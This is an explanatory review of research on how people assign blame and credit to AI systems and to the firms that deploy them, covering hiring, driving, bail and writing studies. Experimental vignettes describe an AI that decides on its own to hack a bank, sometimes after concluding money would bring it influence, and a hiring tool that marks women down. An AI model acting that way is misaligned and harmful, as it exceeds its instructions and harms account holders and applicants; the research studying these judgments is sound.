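# How weaker blame and credit for AI affects the firms that use it

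## Blame, credit and the parties behind an AI decision

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job or whom to release on bail. When one of these decisions does harm, people want to know who is at fault. Psychologists study whether observers blame an AI less than they would blame a person for the same act, and whether they also give it less credit for a good result. Lawyers and economists are more concerned with the firm that chose to use the AI, which might lose less money or reputation over the harm than if one of its employees had done the same thing.

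In experiments reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a software firm that got many applications from women for its engineering jobs but hired almost none of them. An audit traced this to the first round of screening, which rated each application from one to five stars and systematically gave women fewer. Only the applications with the most stars reached the committee that made the decision. Some participants read that an AI tool had rated the applications, and others that a human resources specialist had. The researchers based the story on a tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped, which marked down applications with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". According to Amazon, the tool never went into use.

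### Who controls what

In this story the tool is the firm's own. Suppose instead that the firm licensed it from a software vendor and one of the firm's recruiters runs it. Five parties now have a part in each rating.

The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system on other people, here the hiring firm. It decides whether to use the tool at all, for which jobs, how many stars an applicant needs, whether anybody compares the ratings of men and women, and when to stop. The developer is the organisation that built the system. It chose the data the tool learned from and what the tool learned to predict, and it either tested the result or failed to. The user is the recruiter, who loads the applications and reads the stars, but may lack the time or authority to overrule them. The AI system produces the ratings. The victim is a woman who never hears back, and she controls little beyond what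 she writes in her application.

In real cases, one organisation can be both developer and deployer, and the user can be unconnected to either role, such as a member of the public using a chatbot. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how mock jurors divide fault, leave the developer out of their cases, reasoning that two corporations can settle by contract how to share the risk. Such a contract settles who pays, but not which company the public will be angry at. In the scenarios of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), the developer has the weakest causal control of all the agents. That ranking may not hold in other cases. In the hiring case, for example, the vendor's choice of training data could account for the whole pattern in the ratings.

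### Outrage, blame, punishment and liability

Studies of how people react to an AI's misdeeds measure several things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Outrage is a form of anger. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, point out that people can be angry at anything, even bad weather, without having to justify it. Blame is a judgement about an agent and needs justification, so a person can't decently say "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why." Wrongness is a judgement about an act. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, searched a billion-word corpus of American English for the phrase "how wrong was what" and found no instances, whereas people naturally ask how much blame somebody deserves for what happened.

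According to Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008), judgements of wrongness depend mostly on what the agent believed and wanted, while blame and punishment also depend on the harm the agent caused. If two firms used the same untested tool, one on ten applicants and the other on ten thousand, observers could find the two decisions equally wrong but blame the second firm much more.

Punishment is harder to define because researchers have measured it in many ways, so two studies that report on it may have very little in common. Malle's list includes asking how much punishment someone deserves, recommending fines or jail terms, cutting another player's earnings in an economic game, and mixing hot chili powder into another person's drink.

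Legal liability depends on rules, whatever observers feel. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, describe how far these rules can depart from the wrongdoer's actual state of mind. In negligence cases, courts compare a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, so English courts can hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one. Strict liability goes further, making a party liable for harm with little or no inquiry into its state of mind.

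Even in court, a jury's division of fault does not by itself determine how much money the victim receives. Nguyen and colleagues imagine that a jury finds a victim 1% at fault for an injury with $100,000 in damages. If the law simply deducts her share, she recovers $99,000. Under contributory negligence, which bars recovery by any victim who is even slightly at fault, she recovers nothing.

These measures do differ in practice. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI in bail decisions, the links between causality and blame did not carry over directly to judgements of liability. Bigman and colleagues ask about outrage at the discriminatory acts, since participants might not see an algorithm as a fit target for anger, and ask separately about outrage at the company. Their liability questions cover only intentional discrimination, so a participant who thought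 the firm meant no harm but should pay anyway had no way to say so.

The word "responsibility" causes the most trouble. Malle and colleagues leave it out of their theory as "hopelessly equivocal", because researchers have used it to mean causing a harm, having a duty to prevent it, intending it and deserving blame for it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps the word but measures responsibility separately from blame, as any study that uses the word should at least do.

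### The path model of blame

Malle and colleagues also offer the account of blame that much of the research about AI relies on. They call it the path model because an observer decides how much blame to give by answering a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question.

When the human resources specialist gives women lower ratings, an observer first notices that a norm has been violated and asks whether an agent caused it. The specialist did, so the observer next asks whether it was intentional. If it was, the observer considers the specialist's reasons. A good reason can remove most of the blame, but a dislike of women removes none. If the specialist was following old habits and did not mean to mark women down, the observer instead considers whether the specialist should have prevented the outcome (obligation) and could have done so (capacity). Capacity includes both foreseeing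 the harm and having the means to stop it. The observer blames the specialist for unintended harm only if the specialist had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it.

If the AI tool takes the specialist's place, the process of assigning blame may stop almost at once. On this theory, an agent can be blamed only if it can understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people do not blame infants. An observer who thinks the tool incapable of this can still be angry, but either has nobody to blame or looks for another agent. Malle and colleagues give the example of a dog that bites a child in a park, where people quickly look for the owner, who had a duty to prevent it.

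The hiring firm is in roughly the owner's position. It rated nobody and presumably did not set out to hire fewer women, so its blame depends on obligation and capacity. Employers plainly ought to treat applicants alike. The firm's capacity to prevent the harm depends on whether it could have compared men's and women's star ratings before relying on them. A firm that compared them, saw the gap and carried on is in a worse position, because the observer will now ask for its reasons, and saving money on recruiters is a poor one. If neither the firm nor the vendor nor the recruiter could have foreseen the bias, the path ends with no one to blame, although someone seems to be responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

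Malle and colleagues tested the model by telling people about bad events and letting them ask for more information. Participants asked mostly about causes when they knew only of the event, about intention once they knew that an agent was involved, and about reasons once they knew that the act was intentional. When the researchers offered the information instead, participants favoured the same kinds at the same stages, even with only two seconds to accept or refuse. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence on obligation is sparse. Most experiments describe an agent who obviously had a duty, so they cannot show what happens when the duty is in doubt. This gap matters for a deployer because much of its blame depends on whether it had a duty.

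The psychologist Mark Alicke holds a rival view, that people react to the harm first and then interpret causes and motives to fit that reaction. If he is right, people would blame the firm for a bad enough outcome, whatever it had checked beforehand. Malle considers the evidence for this view indirect, though he is defending his own model.

### Praise

People assign praise and blame differently. In *Asymmetric morality*, Guglielmo and Malle (2019) had 182 students judge good and bad acts on a scale that allowed up to five points of praise or blame. The bad acts drew an average of 3.71 points of blame and the good ones 2.89 points of praise, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for how extreme each act was. The students also distinguished more sharply between thinking about an act and intending it when they blamed than when they praised. Across the whole series of studies,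 this second result held up better than the gap in points. The paper also cites earlier research on side effects, which found that people strongly blame someone who knowingly lets a bad one happen but hardly praise someone who knowingly lets a good one happen.

*Which Matters More* (Li, Xiao and Sun, 2025) compared the effects of intentions and outcomes on blame and praise. Intentions affected blame more than outcomes did (standardised coefficients of 0.70 and 0.26), while outcomes affected praise more. This is compatible with Cushman, who argues that outcomes matter more to judgements of blame than to judgements of wrongness. When participants imagined themselves as the person harmed, outcomes affected blame more than intentions did, so a rejected applicant may give more weight to the outcome than a newspaper reader would when judging the firm.

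These results have conflicting implications for AI. If praise depends on outcomes, a tool should lose little praise for lacking intentions. But a firm that lets its tool do something good is rather like a person who knowingly allows a good side effect, and might get almost no praise. In either case, evidence that people blame an AI less does not show that they praise it less.

### Discount, shifting and dilution

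A blame discount is how much less blame a harmful act receives when an AI did it rather than a person. A credit discount is the equivalent for praise. If observers would give 50 points of praise to a recruiter who doubled the number of women hired, and 35 to a tool with the same result, the credit discount is 15 points. Blame shifting moves blame from one party to another, here from the firm to its AI. Blame dilution spreads blame over so many parties that each receives less, and the total may shrink too. The invented figures below show how much blame each party might receive for the low ratings in each case.

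| Who rated the applicants, and what happened to the blame | Firm | Recruiter | Developer | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| AI, discount only | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| AI, shifting | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| AI, dilution with the total unchanged | 30 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| AI, dilution with a smaller total | 25 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

With a discount only, the rater's blame falls from 40 points to 20 and the firm still carries 60, so the discount doesn't reduce the public's blame of the firm. It might help the firm in court, if the recruiter's 40 points would have fallen on the firm through vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in their work. Under shifting, the AI takes on the recruiter's 40 points and 20 of the firm's. Dilution cuts the firm's share by at least half, and can do so even if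 nobody blames the AI.

How a study asks about blame limits whether it can detect a fall in total blame or a shift between parties. Nguyen and colleagues ask mock jurors to divide 100% of the fault among the parties, so the total cannot fall. Bigman and colleagues use separate scales, so anger at the act can fall without rising anywhere else. Those scales alone do not show whether the anger shifted to another target.

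### The argument in five premises

The worry that AI lets firms escape accountability is really a chain of claims.

1. People blame an AI less than a person for the same harm, and praise it less for the same good result.
2. The missing blame does not all return to the deployer.
3. Expected sanctions shape what deployers do. A sanction is any cost a firm bears for a harm, whether legal (damages, fines) or reputational (lost customers, staff or trust).
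4. Deployers foresee the discount and act on it.
5. The law does not make up the difference.

The chain supports two conclusions. The first is that firms face smaller sanctions for harm when an AI causes it. This doesn't depend on what firms expect or foresee, so it could be true even if no manager had planned it. The second is that firms use AI more, or check it less, because they expect smaller sanctions, and this requires all five links in the chain. Both conclusions assume that weaker blame leads to smaller sanctions, which is far from automatic because outrage, punishment and liability are only loosely related. The claim about praise at least partly counters the worry that firms will use AI more, since a firm that gets less credit for what its AI does well has less reason to use it.

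Any one of the five premises can fail while the others hold. Observers might blame the screening tool as harshly as they would blame the recruiter. They might blame the tool less but shift the rest of the blame to the firm for buying it. Managers might expect a mild public reaction and still check the ratings, because a tool that rejects good engineers costs the firm money. They might also care a great deal about sanctions but never consider how the public sees algorithms, because they bought the tool to read ten thousand applications overnight.

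The law might instead hold the firm fully liable, however lenient the public feels. It has done something similar with dog owners. As Kupfer and colleagues recount, many British and American jurisdictions used to excuse an owner the first time a dog bit someone, assuming the owner could not have known the dog was dangerous. Many have since made owners liable from the first bite.

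## When people blame an AI less than a person, and when they do not

Researchers usually test the first premise by giving some participants a story about a machine that does harm and others the same story about a person. Participants often react less strongly to the machine, but in some experiments they treat the two alike, and in a few they blame the machine more.

### Anger at a biased hiring tool

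Bigman and colleagues first asked participants to judge either the human resources specialist or the algorithm that had given women fewer stars. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the specialist at 72 for prejudice, which the researchers measured with statements such as "dislikes women", and the algorithm at 54. They rated the algorithm much higher for objectivity (51 against 25). Both groups agreed that the rater had discriminated, with average ratings of 89 for the specialist and 80 for the algorithm, but they explained the discrimination differently.

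In the second experiment, 770 Americans rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discriminatory actions. The average was 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. Bigman and colleagues call this gap the algorithmic outrage deficit. The gap divided by the typical spread of the answers (Cohen's d) is 0.42. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups is explained by a third variable. Once they allowed for how prejudiced the rater seemed, the remaining difference in outrage was close to zero. Participants also thought the algorithm had acted less intentionally, which explained some of the gap, but less than perceived prejudice did. This kind of analysis can't prove that perceived prejudice caused the outrage, because people who are already angry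 at a culprit may rate that culprit as more prejudiced.

Bigman and colleagues first recruited 240 people for this sample, and the difference in outrage missed statistical significance (p = 0.098). They then registered a plan to enlarge the sample to about 800. Testing the data twice raises the risk of a false positive, but the difference in the full sample was far too clear for that to explain it. The same thing happened in their sixth study, where the first 480 participants gave p = 0.115 and about twice as many gave p = 0.006. Doubling the second figure to allow for the two tests still gives only 0.012. The effect seems real, but it is small enough that an experiment with 120 recruits in each condition can miss it.

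Five further experiments, in which the algorithm or the person made the hiring decision outright, all found the deficit. They covered discrimination by race, age and gender, and the standardised differences ranged from 0.26 to 0.80. The 0.80 came from the smallest sample, of 122 people, and the 0.26 from the largest, a roughly representative group of 1,503 people in the United Kingdom. Small samples give less reliable estimates, so 0.26 is probably the better guide to how the general public would react.

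In the British sample, men were significantly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. The reduction among women was not quite statistically significant. Bigman and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they did not study people who had themselves suffered the discrimination. Applicants rejected by a tool may be about as outraged as they would be if a person had rejected them.

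To test whether the deficit fades as people learn how algorithms work, the researchers surveyed employees of five Norwegian firms that supply technology to banks. The employees imagined that their own company had given "ultimate power" over hiring engineers to either a program called COMPNET or a man called Mr. Davie, and that the program or the man had penalised any résumé containing the word "women's". Outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 for the program and 6.60 for the man. The gap was widest among employees who said they knew a lot about AI, and there was no gap among those who said they knew the least.

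This study had the weakest design. The researchers did not register it in advance, and a quarter of those who finished it failed the attention check, which left 155. But one result bears directly on sanctions. Employees who read about the program, COMPNET, were about as worried as those who read about Mr. Davie, and about as keen for the company to apologise, hold an internal audit and try to hire more women. They were also about as willing to discard COMPNET as the others were to fire Mr. Davie. A sample this size could easily miss small differences, but people who are slightly less outraged may still want the same things done.

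### Changing the motive

If the deficit exists because algorithms seem free of prejudice, it should shrink when people have a reason to suspect prejudice. In their sixth study, Bigman and colleagues told some participants that COMPNET came from a company that was founded and managed by men, had a reputation for hostility to women, and employed programmers who were 95% male. Others read that it came from a company that was founded and managed by women, employed equal numbers of male and female programmers, and paid them equally. The rest either read about COMPNET without learning anything about its programmers or read about Mr. Davie instead.

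| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Davie | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Program from the sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Program, nothing said about its makers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Program from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When its programmers were sexist, the program caused as much outrage as the man. This is better evidence for the role of motive than the mediation analysis, because the researchers changed the suspected motive themselves. They acknowledge that it isn't conclusive, because participants may simply have disliked the sexist company and let that affect their other judgments.

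The seventh study avoided this problem by leaving out the programmers. All 737 participants in the analysis read about an algorithm. One group read that it was like a human on a hiring committee, with its own tastes and opinions, and the other group read that it was a mathematical process. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 but did not change outrage, which was 52 in both groups. Bigman and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out, because people who see a machine as human-like suspect it more but also trust and forgive it more. This explanation is a guess, since they did not measure trust or forgiveness in this study. The result does show that making an algorithm seem more prejudiced is not always enough to make people angrier about what it did.

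### A person and a machine doing the same thing

All these experiments measured outrage, and people could be only modestly less outraged at an AI than at a person but show a larger difference in blame. Studies that measure blame directly do tend to find larger gaps.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado measured blame using a story about the theft of millions of dollars from hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, a man, Henry Brown, asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack a bank. In another, he tells it to hack the bank. The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The figures below are average blame out of 100.

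| Role in the theft | When an AI had the role | When a human had the role |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked the bank on its or his own initiative | 74 | 94 |
| Hacked the bank as instructed | 47 | 87 |
| Asked only for money | 26 | 50 |
| Told the other to hack the bank | 57 | 87 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every row. The gap was twice as large when the hacker was following instructions (40 points) as when the hacker chose the crime (20 points). Following instructions reduced the human's blame only from 94 to 87, but reduced the AI's much more. Carro and Lagnado think people see a human as free to refuse and a machine as largely under the control of whoever instructs it.

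Some of the gap could come from differences between the samples, because the researchers recruited participants for the original and swapped stories separately, and those who read the swapped versions were on average about seven years older. The swap also changed both the hacker and the other party who could be blamed. Readers judging the AI hacker can blame the man who instructed it, while readers judging the human hacker can shift blame only to an AI. The AI hacker may therefore receive less blame partly because a human shares it, and not only because it is a machine.

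Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, covered a much wider range of wrongs. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral violations into six kinds: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. For each kind, they wrote short scenarios in matching versions, one with a machine and one with a person. In one scenario, a kiosk or a kiosk worker comments on how fat a customer looks in her jeans. In another, a robot or human referee makes bad calls to help a favoured team. In a third, a robot turns its back on its user, or an employee turns their back on the boss.

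The 281 participants in their second study rated the acts almost equally wrong whether machines or people committed them, with averages of 3.41 for machines and 3.56 for people on a five-point scale. But they blamed the machines much less, with averages of 2.34 for machines and 3.88 for people on the same scale. They also thought the machines were much less able to change the outcome, and judged 44% of the machines' acts intentional, compared with 82% of the people's. These results fit the path model, in which blame depends on intention and capacity.

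Maninger and Shank then adjusted for ability, intention, reasons, responsibility and wrongness, and found that very little of the gap remained. For harm, subversion, degradation and oppression, the remaining difference was not significant. For betrayal, participants still blamed machines somewhat less. For unfairness, they blamed a machine somewhat more than they would have blamed a person who seemed equally able and deliberate. Few machines seemed as able and deliberate as a person, however, so participants did not give unfair machines more blame in total.

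Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found a similar difference between judgements of wrongness and blame. Their 513 American participants read that Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or a rainy one diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. The type of agent made no overall difference to how wrong the action seemed. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the man or the company.

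The robot also got less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did, which is the reverse of how people usually judge each other. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that real harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it, so they become reluctant to blame a robot. When nobody is harmed, they suggest, people don't need anyone to answer for it and can blame the robot more freely. If they are right, the gap between blame for robots and blame for people is widest when someone is harmed, which is when blame matters most to victims.

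The effect needs confirmation, however. The drop in blame for the robot was statistically significant only when the robot had known of the risk, and then only barely (p = 0.047). The evidence was much stronger for the broader pattern that outcomes affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the man and the company.

### Equal or greater blame for machines

The best-known contrary result is in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), which Stuart and Kneer summarise. Participants judged a human or a robot who could divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of several. They thought diverting the trolley was less wrong for the robot than for the human, and they blamed the robot more than the human for letting the larger number die. In a follow-up, people judged a human-shaped robot much as they judged a human, but they gave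 a mechanical-looking robot and a computer in a box extra blame for failing to save the larger number.

People in these experiments seem to hold machines to a different rule, under which a machine should save the most lives. Participants blamed the machine less than a human for sacrificing one person and more for refusing to, so whether a study finds less blame for machines depends on which choice its story describes.

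Studies of car crashes have produced the most varied results. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with a main driver and a second driver whose job is to correct the first one's errors. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver holds a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerves into a pedestrian, so only the second driver has made a mistake. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility out of 100. In the first study, making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating, while being human added about 2, a difference that was not reliable after correcting for the number of tests.

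In other stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in, so both make a mistake. Participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine, whichever of them was the main driver. To find out why, Awad and colleagues looked at a machine that drove alone and killed the pedestrian, which scored 76. The machine scored 60 when it was the main driver with a human as the second driver, and 49 when it was the backup to a human. People were evidently willing to blame a machine heavily as long as no human had failed alongside it.

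The size of this second effect outside an experiment is uncertain. It was still about 11 points when participants read what looked like a real newspaper article, but under 3 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The ratings for the machine also combine ratings for the car and its manufacturer, so they do not isolate blame for the software.

Other researchers have found that people blame automated drivers more than human ones. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found this in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, according to Carro and Lagnado's summary, and Stuart and Kneer report two similar results. Liu and Du (2021), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, propose that harm feels worse when something non-human causes it. In *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* (2020), Hong found that the extra blame for an AI driver grew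 with the seriousness of the accident, and suggests that people forgive a human driver a little because they can imagine themselves behind the wheel. Hong's finding contradicts the inverse outcome effect, in which people blamed the robot less when the harm was worse. Perhaps participants sympathise with a driver who makes a mistake but not with a farm manager who pollutes the water, though no experiment here has compared the two directly.

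Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no difference between blame for humans and blame for machines. In their first two studies, participants blamed agents that had violated a norm more than agents that had followed it, and to the same degree whether the agent was a human or a machine. In the third, blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, regardless of which was the machine. They conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans once they see the machines as autonomous actors.

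The pattern may also vary by situation within a single country. *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (Hedrih, 2023) describes research in China in which participants rated an AI's decisions as more immoral than the same decisions by humans in some situations but not others. The research measured judgments of immorality, not blame.

### Why the results differ

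Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. In the story where the AI decides by itself to rob the bank, it received 74 points of blame, while a man who made the same decision received 94. The man who had innocently asked the AI for money received 50, but comparing him with the AI doesn't show whether being a machine makes a difference, because the AI chose to commit a crime and he was only careless. The premise that AI receives less blame should be tested by comparing an AI and a person who do the same thing, because a firm that chooses between a recruiter and a screening tool is filling the same job.

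Even a fair comparison of blame for people and machines can mislead when other people are involved. In scenarios with the same kinds of driver and the same pedestrian death, Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference in blame between human and machine when only one driver erred, but a clear difference when both did. Meier and colleagues likewise found that blaming one agent reduces blame for the other. Firms almost always use machines alongside people, so experiments that leave those people out may overstate the machine's share of blame in practice.

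Perceived motive explains much of the difference between hiring and driving. Hiring involves so many considerations that a low rating for a woman could reflect either prejudice or an honest opinion of her experience, and observers have to guess which. They are less likely to assume prejudice when the rater is software. In a crash caused by a mistake, nobody suspects a human driver of wanting to kill a pedestrian, so a machine's lack of that motive doesn't reduce its blame. An experiment by Hong and Williams (2019), in *Racism, responsibility and autonomy in HCI*, fits this account. As Stuart and Kneer describe it, an AI or a human relied on racist assumptions to decide whether to release a prisoner. With the racism already established, participants blamed the two equally.

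Motive can't be the whole explanation, though, since the human-like hiring algorithm seemed more prejudiced but caused no more outrage. People also consider what sort of mind the machine has. According to Stuart and Kneer, earlier experiments found that people blamed a robot more when it failed for lack of effort than for lack of ability, and blamed AI systems more when they seemed cognitively sophisticated. People also blamed a system more when they had information about how its algorithm worked. Among the Norwegian employees, however, those who knew most about AI were the most lenient towards the program. People who learn about AI in general may come to believe that it has no prejudices, while those who learn about a particular system may come to believe that it knows what it is doing.

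In the fertiliser experiment, people were about as willing to say that the robot knew it would pollute the water as they were to say that the man knew. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people meant this loosely, as when someone says a car "wants" to change lanes, so they offered more cautious wordings, such as that the robot "had information". Participants were no more likely to prefer these wordings for the robot than for the man. But some people will not blame a machine whatever it knows. In the experiments by Malle's group, about 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable with blaming an artificial agent. Lower average blame for machines could therefore reflect a mix of people who judge a machine much as they would a person and people who refuse to blame it at all.

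People blame an AI much more when it has more autonomy, meaning that it chooses more of its own actions, but only up to a point. In the bank story, blame for the AI rose from 47 to 74 when it chose the crime itself. Blame was no higher (73) when the AI also came up with the goal, after deciding that money would bring it influence. Even an AI that seems fully autonomous can apparently get less blame than a human would.

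The results of the older experiments also may not apply to more autonomous AI. A kiosk that insults a customer has almost no autonomy, which partly explains why Maninger and Shank found that people blamed it so much less than a person. The difference may be smaller for an AI agent that plans and carries out a long task.

People apply some rules more readily to humans than to machines. In Maninger and Shank's experiment, 39% of participants saw nothing morally wrong when a machine defied authority, compared with 18% when a person did. A robot has no boss in the ordinary sense and owes nobody loyalty, so it is hard to accuse it of disobedience or betrayal. But a biased result looks unfair whether a person or a machine produced it. Experiments by Malle's group suggest that people may even demand more of the machine in trolley problems.

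### When to expect a discount

A firm whose screening tool marks women down can expect somewhat less outrage than if a person had done it. Discrimination seems worse when it comes from prejudice, and people doubt that software is prejudiced. A tool that sorts applications on request also seems to have little choice. But the difference is likely to be modest. With a standardised difference of 0.26, as in the British sample, a randomly chosen reader of the story about a person would be more outraged than a randomly chosen reader of the story about an algorithm roughly 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The difference could disappear if reporters discovered that the tool's developer was notorious for mistreating women.

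The operator of a driverless taxi that hits a pedestrian is less likely to benefit from weaker blame. Nobody would have suspected a human driver of malice, the error is obvious, and no human in the car shares it. Evidence from car crashes suggests that people would blame the machine about as much as a human driver, and possibly more. If a safety driver also failed to brake, people would probably blame the machine less, though perhaps only slightly.

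If an AI agent breaks the law while carrying out a harmless instruction, people would probably blame it less than a human who did the same, but still blame it heavily. The gap would be much larger if someone had ordered the agent to break the law, and that person would be the obvious one to blame instead.

These predictions concern how people judge one machine for one act. According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people judge all AIs for the actions of one. A firm might therefore receive little blame for what its own system did and still lose trust because of what someone else's system did.

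## Credit for good outcomes produced by AI

Under the first premise, people also praise an AI less than a person for the same good result. Bigman and colleagues tested this in their fourth study by adding companies whose screening had favoured women.

### Two companies with the same record

Each participant read about two technology companies, one where an algorithm rated the applicants and one where a human resources specialist did. Some participants read that both companies were in the worst 5% of the industry for gender equality, because the algorithm and the specialist had systematically marked women down. The rest read that both were in the best 5%, because the algorithm and the specialist had systematically marked women up.

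The 211 people in the analysis then judged each company on a scale from 0 to 100. The positive score below averages their agreement that the company deserved praise, that it should be rewarded, and that they were happy with its hiring decisions. The negative score does the same for blame, punishment and anger.

| Treatment of women | Score | Company with the algorithm | Company with the specialist |
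|---|---|---|---|
| Marked up | Positive | 41.9 | 50.8 |
| Marked up | Negative | 28.2 | 20.2 |
| Marked down | Negative | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Marked down | Positive | 14.4 | 14.5 |

The company with the algorithm got 9.0 points less praise than the company with the specialist when women did well (a credit discount of about 18%) and 5.3 points less condemnation when women did badly (a blame discount of about 9%). The credit discount looks twice as large, but different people judged the good and bad records, and Bigman and colleagues do not report a direct test of the difference. The percentages are also rough, because a score of 50 on this scale means neither agreeing nor disagreeing. On average, participants were neutral about praising the company with the specialist and leaned slightly against praising the one with the algorithm.

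The company with the algorithm also drew 8 points more criticism for its good record, which the researchers had not expected. Praise exceeded criticism by 31 points for the company with the specialist, but by only 14 for the one with the algorithm.

Some participants probably criticised both companies because they thought marking women up was unfair to men, but that doesn't explain why the company using the algorithm was criticised more. Participants may have disliked letting software judge job applicants, whatever the result. If so, that dislike presumably also added to the condemnation of the company whose algorithm discriminated, and the blame discount would have been larger without it. A cleaner test of praise would use a rater that removed an existing bias and favoured nobody.

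Bigman and colleagues attribute the weaker praise to motive, since an algorithm has no wish to help women. They did not measure perceived motive in this study, but the two companies' outcomes were identical, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that praise depends mostly on outcomes. They also suspect that judging the companies side by side made the difference more noticeable. Newspaper readers usually hear about one company at a time, so their reactions to the two might differ less.

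### Customers who get good news

In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) studied people directly affected by a decision, such as customers applying for a loan or a membership, rather than bystanders like Bigman's participants. Across ten studies, customers reacted less positively when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did. The difference was smaller when they were rejected.

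Managers had predicted otherwise. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?* that companies often hesitate to use algorithms because they worry about customers who get bad news. He explains the actual pattern by saying that customers like to see an acceptance as a sign of their own merit, which is easier when a person made the decision. Customers who are refused, he says, protect their self-esteem by blaming the person or algorithm that refused them.

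In one of the studies, everyone who applied to a country club got in. Applicants felt better about the club when a person called Sam had reviewed their application than when a robot had. They felt about as good about the club when the reviewer was an algorithm with a cartoon face, also called Sam, as when it was the person.

### Drivers and their assistants

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Intelligence brings responsibility*. Their 746 participants read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility while a car with right of way approached. In some versions, an AI assistant warned the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and in others it was inactive. The driver either crashed or avoided the crash.

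Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were on a scale from −100 to 100. They rated an active assistant 86 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for a crash, while the driver's rating differed by only 3 points. The assistant scored 68 points below the driver after a crash, but about the same as the driver when there was no crash. Ratings of praise and blame followed the same pattern, even though participants described the assistant as a tool.

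This does not contradict a credit discount, because no version of the story put a person in the assistant's place. Longin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also held human advisers more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones, so a passenger who shouted a warning might have gained just as much from a good outcome. The pattern may also be reasonable, because a warning that prevents a crash clearly helps, while one that fails to prevent it is not obviously a mistake.

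The driver is a better comparison for the company that used an algorithm in Bigman and colleagues' study, because both relied on an AI. When the assistant was active, the driver was held 28 points less responsible for a crash and 43 points less responsible for avoiding one, so the driver, like the company, lost more credit than blame. The two drops come from separately recruited samples, so the difference between them is less certain than the drops themselves. An AI can get plenty of credit even when whoever uses it gets less, but Bigman and colleagues asked only about the companies, so they could not see how much credit went to the algorithm.

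Longin and colleagues also tested a warning device without AI, and it did not significantly reduce the driver's responsibility for a crash. They did not test this device with an avoided crash, so their results don't show whether an ordinary device would also reduce the driver's credit.

### People who write with AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, raises the same question about individual users. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that its users can deserve full blame for bad results but little credit for good ones. People can deserve blame simply for being careless, so someone who publishes harmful text without checking it is still to blame even if a machine wrote it. Deserving credit takes effort, talent or sacrifice, and typing a short prompt may involve very little of these. Porsdam Mann and colleagues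 warn of "achievement gaps", in which AI produces useful things that no human can claim as an achievement.

That argument is about what people deserve. To find out how the public assigns credit and blame, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,802 people in four countries in the summer of 2023 for *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*. Participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. Robin had either written the post by hand, generated it with a standard large language model such as ChatGPT, or generated it with a model further trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post either helped many people or misinformed them. The table shows the change in credit or blame, out of 100, compared with writing by hand. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

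| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

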